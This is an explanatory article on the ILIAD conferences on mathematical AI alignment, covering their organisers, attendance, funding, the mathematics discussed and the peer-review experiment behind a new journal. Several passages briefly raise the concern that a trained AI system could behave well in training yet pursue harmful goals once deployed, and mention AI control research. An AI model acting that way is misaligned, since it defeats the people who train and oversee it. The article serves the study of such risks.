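# The ILIAD conferences on mathematical AI alignment

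## What are the ILIAD conferences, and who organises, attends and funds them?

ILIAD is a conference on the mathematics of AI alignment, held each August at Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California. It is meant for somewhat more than a hundred researchers. The first meeting, in 2024, was called ILIAD. The organisers named the 2025 meeting ODYSSEY and the 2026 meeting AENEID, after other ancient epics. The names are not acronyms. A nonprofit also named Iliad, which started in 2025, now runs the series along with courses, fellowships and smaller conferences.

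AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large number of numerical settings until its output scores well, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. A good score in training does not guarantee that the system will pursue the right goals in other situations. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from the funder Open Philanthropy, described the danger as systems that "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people in doing so. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers alignment researchers up to £1 million each, and sometimes more, through its Alignment Project, which seeks contributions from fields as varied as cognitive science, learning theory and information theory.

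ILIAD is a meeting for people who approach AI alignment through definitions and theorems. In much of alignment research, people instead run experiments, training or probing existing models and measuring what happens.

### Why the organisers wanted a separate meeting

The fullest explanation came eight months after the first conference, in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, 2025), by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the conference's organisers, and the physicist Jess Riedel. They wrote mainly about the conference's papers, but their reasons apply to the meeting as well. In their account, much early alignment work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, and on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Since deep learning took off, far more people work on alignment and safety, but they do so at machine-learning conferences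 and inside companies, and they lean towards near-term problems and ideas that an experiment can test. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel accept that some of this is justified, since capable models guide theory and make very useful tests possible.

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel argue that academic journals and conferences are a poor fit for alignment research that is conceptual, mathematically abstract or aimed at the long term. People publish it as forum posts or discuss it privately, so the best critics may never see it. Academics and alignment researchers have also come to distrust each other. Some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy, ignorant of earlier literature and prone to repeating work already done. Some alignment researchers think academics are slow, incremental, preoccupied with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel find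 substantial truth in many of the charges on both sides, and wanted a central venue to bring the two groups together. They cite game theory and cybernetics as precedents, saying that a first conference followed by a journal helped both fields develop faster.

They give no count of good papers that failed to find a venue, so their case relies on their own experience of the field. The turnout partly supports it. About 120 people came to the first meeting, and more had applied than could come. That is evidence of demand for a free week of mathematical discussion in Berkeley, but weaker evidence that the participants had nowhere else to take their work.

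In *Announcing ILIAD*, the organisers called the conference's theme "ecumenical" and gave its goal as "finding the True Names of AI alignment". Alignment theorists use "True Name" as slang for a mathematical definition of an idea so exact that a system could push as hard as possible towards the defined quantity and still deliver what people meant by the idea. Most everyday measures fail that test. For example, an exam result is not the True Name of understanding, because a school that pushes hard enough on exam results can raise them without teaching its pupils any more. The people who came to ILIAD disagree about which branch of mathematics is most likely to yield such definitions, which may be why the organisers invited researchers from several branches.

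The ILIAD organisers also chose to hold an unconference, a meeting at which participants propose and lead sessions themselves instead of listening to speakers a committee picked months ahead. The organisers of an unconference typically supply rooms and a timetable with open slots, and anyone present can claim one for a talk, a problem session or a debate. The ILIAD organisers thought this the best way to release what they called "latent creative energies". They also admitted that so much freedom "can be scary", and promised plenty of organised sessions for anyone who did not want to direct their own week. Participants could follow as many or as few of the organised tracks as they liked.

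### The three meetings

| Meeting | Dates | Size announced beforehand | Attendance reported by the organisers | Deadline to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | 28 August to 3 September 2024 | 100+ | about 120 | 30 June |
| ODYSSEY | 25 to 29 August 2025 | 100+ | 100+ | 1 June |
| AENEID | 3 to 7 August 2026 | 150 to 200 | no figure found | 1 July |

Nora Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel announced the first meeting on 5 June 2024, twelve weeks before it opened. They advertised a five-day event, although the dates they gave cover seven days. Tickets were free, and people could ask for help with travel and accommodation. Some participants could sleep on site in shared rooms.

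Beside the sessions that participants would organise for themselves, the announcement had five workshop tracks, each with its own leader:

- Jesse Hoogland led singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour.
- Paul Riechers led computational mechanics, James Crutchfield's theory of the smallest internal state that a predictor of a process must keep.
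- Daniel Herrmann led agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, decide and cooperate.
- Tom Everitt led causal incentives, which uses causal diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to observe or influence.
- John Wentworth led "How It All Fits Together", a track on where the field had come from and where it was going.

One reader commenting on the announcement asked what the letters in ILIAD stood for, and others made up answers, including "International League of Intelligent Agent Deconfusion".

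The organisers began planning earlier for the second meeting. They posted *Announcing ILIAD2* on 3 April 2025, almost five months before the event, and gave people about two months to apply instead of three and a half weeks. They now described the whole event as an unconference with "participant-led programming" and named no track leaders. Some sessions were probably still grouped by subject, because the conference homepage later described ODYSSEY as "multi-track".

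The list of topics kept the four mathematical fields from 2024 and added safety-by-debate and scalable oversight. In safety-by-debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. Scalable oversight is the broader search for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check. Both new topics concern how humans might supervise a capable system, whereas most of the 2024 tracks dealt with what such a system is and how it learns or decides. The organisers also tied the papers more closely to the conference by inviting authors to submit beforehand and promising a featured talk to anyone whose paper reviewers had provisionally accepted.

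The organisers planned a larger third meeting. *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* gives the expected attendance as 150 to 200 people, though further down it keeps the older wording, "100+ person conference". The format, venue, free tickets and topics were unchanged from 2025. The 2024 schedule, which the organisers had left online, gave an idea of what the week might be like.

It is unclear how far AENEID met those plans. Web searches have found no attendance figure, programme or participant's account, so the figure of 150 to 200 remains a forecast. There is indirect evidence that the week went ahead. According to *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*, the nonprofit planned a three-week course at Lighthaven from 10 August, immediately after the conference, and its staff later reported about 37 participants on an August course in Berkeley. But the course could have run without the conference,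 and the report on it does not cover AENEID's size or content.

### Who attends, and how the organisers choose them

For 2024 the organisers published the names of eleven speakers who had confirmed by June: Daniel Murfet, Hoogland, Adam Shai, Lucius Bushnaq, Everitt, Riechers, Scott Garrabrant, Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Fernando Rosas and Crutchfield. The list was strong for its purpose, which was to attract applicants. It included four of the five track leaders, and Crutchfield, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, founded one of the fields on the programme. But the organisers drew it up before applications had closed, and some of the speakers may not have attended in August.

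The 2025 meeting shows why the caution is worth keeping. In April the organisers named six confirmed attendees: Garrabrant, Murfet, Crutchfield, Hoogland, Shai and Jacob Hilton. After the conference the homepage, of which Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* holds a copy from March 2026, had fourteen names under the same heading. Garrabrant and Crutchfield were not among them. They may have dropped out, or the organisers may have had other reasons for leaving them off. (The wiki's own summary of the page is wrong: its compilers expand ILIAD into a phrase about defence agencies, and nothing on the homepage supports that.)

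Those fourteen names are the best available evidence of who was at ODYSSEY, and eight of them come with an affiliation. Two worked at universities: Murfet at Melbourne, and Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon and the Santa Fe Institute. Four were at small research organisations outside the universities. Riechers and Shai were at Simplex, which applies computational mechanics to neural networks, and Hilton was at the Alignment Research Center. Hoogland is a co-founder and the executive director of Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, according to MATS's profile *Jesse Hoogland*. The other two worked at companies: Bushnaq at Goodfire, which interprets the insides of AI models, and Andrew Critch at Notadoctor.ai.

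The other six appear without an affiliation: Wentworth, Anders Sandberg, Richard Ngo, Daniel Polani, Adam Goldstein and Emmett Shear. Polani is a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, Ngo used to work at OpenAI, and Shear co-founded the video-streaming company Twitch.

Six of the fourteen had also been listed as speakers for 2024, so the meeting has a core of regulars, most of them from the groups that work on singular learning theory and computational mechanics. None of the eight affiliations is with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the companies that build many of the most capable models, although Everitt, of Google DeepMind, led a track in 2024. The lack of such affiliations fits the organisers' description of a field that developed at some distance from the large laboratories, but fourteen names out of more than a hundred are weak evidence, especially since the organisers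 picked them to advertise the event. No comparable list has turned up for 2026, since the organisers announced AENEID without naming anyone.

Everyone else had to apply. In the first year, an applicant who posts as Lorxus complained of not getting an invitation, and an organiser replied that there were many more applications than places, which had forced "some tough choices". In 2025 the organisers encouraged anyone "interested in mathematical approaches to AI alignment" to apply, but gave no standard for admission. For its courses and fellowship of autumn 2026, Iliad told applicants that it would select them by estimated mathematical strength. The conference organisers may apply a similar test, but they do not mention one in any of the three announcements.

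Reports from people other than the organisers are scarce for every year. One appears in *Research Reflections*, whose author spent a summer on a paper for ILIAD after a conversation with Garrabrant. The author had previously admired Garrabrant's mathematical work from a slight distance. While writing the paper, the author unexpectedly connected that work to other ideas, including Critch's on the boundaries of agents, and it came to feel urgent, "like the beginning of a calculation I wanted to complete". The author also thought the paper left much to be desired. The account illustrates well what the organisers hope for, but the author credits the conversation and the writing rather than the conference itself, and already belonged to this circle of researchers.

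### From a conference to a nonprofit

The conference predates Iliad, the nonprofit that now runs it, which started in May 2025. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel held the first meeting in 2024, with a Gmail address as the contact, and applications for the second were already open when Iliad started. By the time of AENEID, the contact address for applicants was at Iliad's own domain.

Gietelink Oldenziel is Iliad's executive director. In a 2026 post for Iliad, its director of education wrote that it had 15 to 20 full-time staff across operations and research. About 15 people had written the material for the first course, each on their own speciality, and the director of education credited the course's breadth to the network of researchers that Gietelink Oldenziel had built over the years. The director of education also described Iliad as "a chaotic place", where priorities and reporting lines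 change quickly and staff often commit to a project before they have a clear plan for it. This description was meant partly to warn applicants and partly to attract them.

Other staff have done some of the announcing and organising. The AENEID announcement is among David Udell's posts. Udell had also joined Gietelink Oldenziel and two others in announcing a smaller conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University, in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (2025). Ammann's name does not appear on the CMU announcement.

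In a job advertisement, Iliad lists its activities as a four-week course, a research fellowship, "a range of conferences", an internal research team, and the incubation of research organisations and an academic journal. The yearly meeting in Berkeley probably helps Iliad find people for its other activities. Iliad scheduled its August 2026 course for the week after AENEID, on the same site, so that people could attend the conference and stay on to study.

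### Who pays

Tickets were free in all three years, and the organisers offered help with travel and accommodation to those in need, though from 2025 onwards they warned that they might not be able to help everyone who asked. A week at a hired venue with more than a hundred people is expensive, so most of the money has to come from donors.

The only donor known by name is Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of work on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. (It has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, according to the editor's note in Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*.) It made two grants totalling $326,630 to an organisation named Epistea for the 2025 meeting, ODYSSEY. In July 2025 its grant list had a single entry for the meeting, of $200,000 under the title "AI Safety Conference", so the remaining $126,630 seems to have been added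 later. If exactly 100 people attended, the grants come to a little under $3,300 per person. ODYSSEY's total budget is unknown, so we don't know what share of it the grants covered.

Epistea is a Czech organisation that supports projects on rationality and on reducing existential risk. The organisers do not mention it in their announcement of ODYSSEY. It most likely received and administered the money on their behalf, which would make sense because Iliad was only three months old when the conference opened and new nonprofits often cannot yet accept large grants.

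Open Philanthropy listed its $200,000 grant for the conference under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", its category for efforts to bring more people and institutions into a field. It listed AI research grants separately, and these could be much larger. For example, the University of Texas at Austin received $1.65 million to study AI safety and computational complexity theory, which is also mathematical work.

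Web searches have turned up no named funder for the 2024 or 2026 meetings, or for Iliad itself, though Iliad may well name its supporters on its own website. A draft site for The Iliad Project, which describes itself there as the nonprofit behind the conference series, has the line "We are financially supported by:" with no names in the text after it, but logos may have filled that space. Iliad depends on grants to some degree, since it has advertised for a coordinator whose duties include writing applications "to keep Iliad's funding pipeline healthy". Its director of education said the courses would expand in 2027 only if Iliad had the money and enough people applied.

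## What mathematics do participants work on, and can it help align AI systems?

The four mathematical fields on the ILIAD programme all bear on why good behaviour in training may not carry over to other situations. Infinitely many systems would behave identically on the training inputs but differently elsewhere. Training favours some of these systems over others because of the design of the network, the training method and the order of the data. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda for the Alignment Project, calls these preferences inductive biases. In the worst case UK AISI considers, they favour a system that behaves well throughout training but pursues harmful goals once people rely on it.

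Little material from individual ILIAD sessions is public. Crutchfield's *Selected Talks* lists a lecture he gave there on 30 August 2024, "History and Future of Computational Mechanics: From Energy to Information and Back Again", without slides or a recording. Published research by the track leaders and other participants is a better guide to the mathematics, though it is not a record of what they presented at Lighthaven.

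### Singular learning theory: which solution does training find?

Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, w1 and w2, and is trained to reduce a loss, or error, of w1² + w2². The model is perfect only when both numbers are zero. Neural networks resemble a model whose loss is instead w1²w2². That model is perfect whenever either number is zero, so its perfect settings form a cross instead of a point.

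The learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the set of nearly perfect settings shrinks as the allowed loss ε decreases. The volume of settings with a loss below ε shrinks in proportion to ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where m is a correction called the multiplicity. For the loss w1² + w2², these settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. For the loss w1²w2², on a square running from −1 to 1 in each direction, they fill an area of 2√ε × (2 + log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. When ε is 0.0001, the disc covers about 0.008% of the square and the second region covers 5.6%.

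Watanabe proved that this geometry affects what a Bayesian learner comes to believe. Such a learner gives each region of settings a weight of e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. For n examples, and leaving out terms that stay bounded as n grows,

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Here L is the loss per example at the region's best setting, and the logarithms are natural ones. Both of the toy losses reach zero, so only the later terms matter. At n = 10,000, F is 9.2 for w1² + w2² and 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4 for w1²w2². The gap of 6.8 gives the second model about 920 times as much weight. (Integrating over the square, which brings the missing constants back in, gives about 630.)

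The formula also allows for sudden changes during learning. For example, a crude solution might have λ = 10 and a loss of 0.001 per example, while an exact one has λ = 20 and no loss. At 10,000 examples, the crude solution has the lower free energy, 102 against 184. At 200,000 examples, the exact one does, 244 against 322. The learner switches near 117,000 examples, although only the amount of data has changed.

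*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for stages of this kind in a real network. The researchers trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters for 50,000 steps. At intervals they estimated a local version of the learning coefficient by sampling parameter settings close to the current one. They divided training into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then checked what the model could do in each. The model first learned which words tend to follow which, then longer common phrases. Between roughly steps 8,500 and 17,000 it developed induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next.

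That is good evidence that the learning coefficient tracks real changes in a network as it develops. But the model was very small, and the researchers matched stages to abilities only after training had finished. Watanabe's theorem is also at best an approximation for gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. UK AISI still lists as an open problem whether local learning coefficients can predict changes in a model's capabilities or honesty.

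Developers would also want to know how to change the outcome. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how each attention head in a model of the same size would respond if the training data shifted slightly towards, say, computer code or legal text. The pattern of responses separated induction heads from heads that complete stock phrases, without using labels for either type. UK AISI asks whether the same technique could be reversed to find what change in the data would produce a desired change in behaviour.

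### Computational mechanics: what does a good predictor keep track of?

Imagine a process with three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then prints a letter: the name of its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer who sees only the letters can do no better than keep a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and update it after every letter. In symbols,

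new belief = bT(x) / (the sum of the entries of bT(x))

where b is the old belief written as a row of numbers and T(x) is a table giving, for every pair of states, the probability of moving from the first to the second and printing the letter x.

An observer who starts with a belief of one third in each state and sees an A updates to 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If the next letter is B, the observer first allows for the chance that the state has changed, which gives 77.25%, 11.375% and 11.375%. Multiplying these by each state's chance of printing B gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009, and dividing by their total gives about 36%, 59% and 5%. The observer now thinks state B is the most likely, but because of the earlier A, still considers state A more likely than the third state.

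Any belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For many processes of this kind, plotting the beliefs that result from every possible sequence of letters produces a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Riechers and colleagues (2024), among them Gietelink Oldenziel, asked whether a neural network would contain that shape. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next letter of such a process without showing it the hidden states. Then they looked for a linear map from the network's internal activity to the correct belief, and when they plotted the result, the fractal appeared.

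A network trained to predict the next letter needs only that letter's probabilities, and in this process those probabilities already determine the belief. To test whether the network learns more than it needs, the researchers tried a second process, in which some different beliefs give identical predictions for the next letter and differ only in their predictions for later ones. The network still represented those beliefs differently, with the information spread over several layers, so it had learned more about the future than predicting the next letter required.

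A transformer's attention mechanism handles earlier letters in parallel, so it cannot simply apply the update one letter at a time. A later paper, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), works out a restricted form of the update that attention can perform, and uses it to predict attention patterns and intermediate shapes inside small trained networks.

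These are among the clearest cases of a theory predicting what researchers should find inside a network. The researchers know the correct beliefs because they wrote the process, and nobody has a comparable table of correct beliefs for English. An overseer also needs to know a system's goals, which can differ between systems with the same beliefs.

### Agent foundations: would an AI share our concepts?

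An instruction to an AI system usually refers to things in the world, such as people or diamonds. If the system divides the world up differently from its users, it may have nothing inside it that corresponds to those words. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) sets out conditions under which a concept must carry over from one mind to another.

Two photographs show the same playing card, each on a table chosen independently. Anyone can read the card's identity from either photograph alone, a property Wentworth and Lorell call redundancy. An observer who already knows the card learns nothing more about one photograph from seeing the other, a property called mediation. A variable with both properties, such as the card's identity here, is a natural latent.

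Suppose a person and an AI system make the same predictions about the photographs, and the system has some internal variable M that mediates between the photographs. Then M must determine the card. Given M, the two photographs are independent, so a reading of the card from the first is independent of a reading from the second. But the two readings always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So once M is fixed, the card is fixed. Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions in which the conditions hold only approximately, which matters because few real concepts meet them exactly. For example, we can learn little about a coin's bias from two tosses, but a good deal from each of two batches of a thousand tosses.

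The theorem guarantees that the concept can be computed from M but gives no method for finding the computation among billions of numbers. It also assumes that the person and the system predict the same things, which is least likely when the system has far more information than the person. Concepts such as fairness may satisfy neither condition. Even a complete solution would only let people refer to the right thing, and they would still have to make the system pursue it.

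Other participants have built on this research. *Research Reflections* describes Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation*, a paper for the 2025 conference, as a mathematical leap forward for Wentworth's programme, although Eisenstat disagrees with Wentworth on some of the philosophy. It also reports that several lines of work seemed to be converging, after a decade in which research partners had seemed to drift apart, and that another participant, Steve Petersen, was keen to unite the competing theories of abstraction. One of ILIAD's founders replied that they had started the conference because they sensed such common ground. *Research Reflections* admits to only a "murky" view of the common idea, and nobody has yet written down the unified theory.

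### Causal incentives: what must a robust agent know?

Everitt's field represents a decision as a diagram of arrows. When a doctor is choosing a treatment, one arrow runs from illness to cough, because the illness causes the cough, and another from cough to treatment, because the doctor hears the cough before deciding. Two more run from illness and from treatment to recovery. If someone gives every patient a syrup that stops coughs, a doctor who has only learned that coughing goes with illness will stop treating sick people, but a doctor who knows which way the arrows point will realise that patients who aren't coughing may still be ill.

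Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a general form of this point in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. If an agent chooses optimally under a wide enough range of such interventions, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram, with its probabilities, for every variable that influences the outcome. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows roughly in proportion to the agent's shortfall when that shortfall is small.

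The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat patients without examining them, and treating a healthy patient is as bad as leaving an ill one untreated. An experimenter makes a random fraction q of patients ill, tells the doctor the value of q, and raises it until the doctor switches to treating everyone. An optimal doctor switches when exactly half the patients are ill. If that happens at q = 0.375, the natural rate of illness p must satisfy 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 20%. The doctor never stated that figure, but must in some sense have had it to switch at the right point. Richens and Everitt combine many such tests to recover the whole diagram.

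The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must know which intervention has taken place. The best decision must depend on the situation, since otherwise the agent could ignore its surroundings. The decision must not alter the other variables that affect the outcome, which rules out most tasks where an agent acts repeatedly on the world. The result also holds only for "almost all" diagrams, leaving out cases where probabilities happen to cancel. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with repeated action. It proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, but it assumes that the agent can observe that environment fully.

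The theorems give alignment researchers a reason to expect that any sufficiently robust agent contains a model of the world, and in principle a way to extract that model from the agent's behaviour alone. Real language models are far from optimal under arbitrary interventions, so it is an empirical question how much of their causal knowledge could be recovered this way.

### Is theory the right way to work on alignment?

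Wentworth sharply criticized the rest of the field in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a "postmortem" he posted in December 2024. He compared most alignment researchers to the man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that they work on problems where progress is easy and avoid the ones that would decide whether a much more capable system is safe. He attributed this largely to selection, because people who attempt the hard problems have little to show for it and tend to leave, while those who choose easier ones publish, win funding and train new researchers. He wanted the field to recruit people with stronger technical training, at about the level of a physics postdoc.

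The mechanism is plausible, but Wentworth did not measure how much of the field it describes. It may also apply to theorists, who can choose a problem because they can prove a theorem about it. A process with three known hidden states, for example, is very easy to study.

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's team on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence, has nearly the opposite worry. He gave a keynote in March 2026 at a London workshop held by the nonprofit FAR.AI. According to the hosts' summary, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), he argued that many theoretical proposals are disconnected from how companies train and deploy models. He thinks theory has the most effect when it addresses something practitioners care about, makes testable predictions, offers a concrete solution, and accounts for computing costs and the difficulty of implementation.

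In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025, Shah had explained why those costs matter so much. Speaking for himself rather than his employer, he said that a model such as Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, from speed to the number of languages it speaks, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly upset others. His team therefore has more ideas than it can implement. He advised outsiders to treat companies as if they were apathetic, and to spell out exactly what a company should do and why it would do no harm elsewhere.

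By that standard, some of the four fields are closer to being useful than others. Singular learning theory and computational mechanics make predictions that people can test on networks and have already tested on small ones. The theorems about causal models and natural latents give engineers almost no guidance on what to change. Shah's advice still allows for ideas without a finished product. The outside research he found most useful was work on AI control by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. He mainly credited it with a conceptual framework, including the distinction between models a developer can and cannot trust.

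The most developed published answer to this kind of criticism comes from Sequent, a new nonprofit whose founders include Hoogland, Murfet and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of UK AISI. The founders want grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. They regard most work at the AI companies as reactive, because it fixes observed faults without explaining when the fixes will fail. Hoogland made a similar case in a September 2025 talk. Engineers needed a science of steam engines to prevent disasters, and AI developers are in a comparable position, according to the talk's summary (Hoogland 2025, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*).

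Sequent's founders hope for both a better scientific understanding of how networks learn and an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare once the amount of training and data is large enough. They would prove this under simplifying assumptions, because they do not expect to prove it for neural networks as they are, and then try to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as they can. In debate, for instance, a theorem may establish that two AI debaters do best by being honest once neither can gain by changing strategy. The theorem is useless if training never reaches that point, so the founders want learning theorists to work out which outcomes training can reach.

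Sequent's founders also argue for theory because they expect AI systems to do much of the research. The main danger then is that these systems will produce many results that look right but are wrong. Aleksandr Bowkis of UK AISI warned at the London workshop that people and other AI agents may not easily notice such errors, and that related errors can compound, according to the hosts' account, *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. Theory gives researchers a second way to catch errors, besides experiment. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and they were encouraged when an AI system disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

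This is a good argument for automating proofs, but a weaker one for automating the choice of what to prove. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition of safety, but not that the definition captures what people meant. The founders acknowledge that good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They also concede that they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, that automation may not work in time, and that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. The last point is close to Shah's complaint. Their proposed remedy is to work at a larger scale. They hope to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, so that theorists can work beside strong engineers.

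Shah and Sequent's founders disagree most about how much warning people will get. Shah told Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment is plausible, but that no argument he knows shows it is the default outcome. He expects researchers, looking perhaps a year ahead, to see most problems coming and deal with them through ordinary experiments. If he is right, theory is useful mainly where it speeds up this process. But experiments on weaker systems may miss some failures if those failures appear only once a system is too capable to correct. In that case, even a rough theory of when good behaviour carries over to more capable systems would be very useful.

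Some theoretical results could be useful on either view. Resolution, another group that relies on theory, plans to combine mathematical models with scaled-down experiments that imitate problems expected only in AI above human level. According to Tom Reed's summary of its plans, the group can help without a complete proof of safety. It could show that one family of training algorithms handles a particular obstacle and another does not, so that a company would know which to scale up.

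## How are the conference papers reviewed, and how did this lead to a journal?

Researchers who rely on definitions and proofs need competent people to check them. The ILIAD organisers started the Proceedings, a collection of reviewed papers issued with the 2024 and 2025 conferences, to provide that checking and to ease the distrust between academics and alignment researchers. The experiment has since grown into a separate journal.

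Seb Farquhar, who had his own idea for a journal with paid reviewers, doubted a claim he had heard that alignment researchers already get good feedback from colleagues and on the Alignment Forum. He argued that authors probably seek too little criticism from people who think differently, because it is uncomfortable to receive and hard to use, and that too few people offer careful criticism, because it takes a lot of work. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel reason similarly. They treat researchers' time as the scarce resource, and want to combine the close reading of a good journal with the speed of a forum, where the people who respond to a paper are those most interested in it.

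### The first issue

The editors, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, released nine workshop papers in April 2025, about eight months after the first conference. Several people had warned them that the job would be enormous. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, which the editors assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. By their own account, the editors had little experience running a review, struggled to apply a consistent standard, and put other work first. They called the delay "silly" and said that two months should be the maximum.

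The editors had worried mainly that too few people would submit, but enough did. They judged the overall quality of the nine papers to be good, but they had accepted those papers themselves. Their account doesn't name the papers, so their judgment is hard to check.

### The redesigned review of 2025

For the second issue, tied to ODYSSEY, the editors planned to pay reviewers and match them to papers they were qualified to judge. Authors could submit a PDF made with any software. They could also publish the same paper elsewhere, before or afterwards, which makes the Proceedings non-archival. The editors would post each manuscript publicly during review, and anyone could submit a review without being invited.

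The discussion itself was to stay private and take place on OpenReview, a website that many machine-learning conferences use for peer review. Reviewers would start out anonymous. After submitting a first report, each reviewer would see the other reports and the authors' replies, and could then challenge them.

If the editors accepted a paper, they would ask one reviewer to write a reviewer abstract, to appear beside the authors' own. A conventional journal uses hours of an expert's time but publishes only the decision to accept the paper. The reviewer abstract was meant to preserve more of what the reviewers had learned. The suggested length was 150 to 500 words, covering the paper's caveats, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Under the instructions, reviewers were to describe a fault explicitly instead of calling something weak. The authors had to accept the text, and any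 reviewer could sign it.

Reviewers would earn $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not the review was favourable, plus $100 for the reviewer abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at $300 each, the total would be about $850 per paper, including the abstract. Authors and reviewers had to release their work under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit.

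Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues had expected authors and reviewers to quarrel over the reviewer abstracts, but they reported very little conflict (*An Alignment Journal*, April 2026). The first reports arrived promptly, while replies after the conference were slow. ODYSSEY opened on 25 August, two months after the 25 June submission deadline, so papers still in review after the conference missed the two-month target.

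The trial provides little evidence about whether payment improves reviewing. More than seven months after the conference, the editors had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme. They had no unpaid group for comparison, and they acknowledged that the first reports might have arrived promptly because of the conference deadline.

In their accounts, the editors give no totals of submissions or acceptances for 2025. Before the deadline, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel described the Proceedings as small, with about 25 submissions, but did not say whether this was the count for the first issue or a forecast for the second. Web searches found no 2026 issue. The editors may have put their effort into the journal instead.

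### Three papers from the second issue

The Alignment Journal's editors have reprinted both abstracts for three papers accepted in 2025. They chose these papers to showcase the reviewer abstracts, so the three may not be typical.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) addresses a question about the limits of interpretability, the attempt to understand an AI model from its internal workings. The conjecture, from the Alignment Research Center, concerns circuits built at random. For example, a random reversible circuit that turns 15 bits into 15 bits has 1,024 possible inputs that end in five zeros. Each has about a 1 in 32 chance of giving an output that also ends in five zeros, so the chance that none does is less than one in a hundred trillion.

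According to the conjecture, every circuit with such a rare property has a short explanation for it that a computer can check quickly, using a test that no explanation could pass for 99% of random circuits. If the conjecture is true, researchers could hope to find the structure behind rare behaviour. If it is false, AI models may well contain behaviour that nobody can explain.

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted a version for neural networks, in which the rare property is that no input from a given set makes all the outputs negative. They needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are almost independent. They proved that very wide, deep networks meet this requirement exactly when the activation function (the function each unit applies to its input) is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs.

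The proof follows the correlation k between a layer's responses to two different inputs. In the next layer the correlation becomes

C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / (a₀² + a₁² + 2a₂² + 6a₃² + …)

where the numbers a₀, a₁ and so on describe the activation function, and a₀ is its average. If a₀ is not zero, even uncorrelated responses become correlated one layer later. A common activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, has an average of about 0.4. Starting from a correlation of 0.5, three layers of ReLU raise it to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74, and further layers push it towards 1. If we subtract the average from ReLU, the correlation instead falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and goes on towards zero.

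The result is preliminary, since it does not show whether the conjecture holds for these networks. It also relies on an approximation, and for most activation functions the network's width must grow exponentially with its depth. The anonymous reviewer called it useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", which a reader could not have learned from the abstract.

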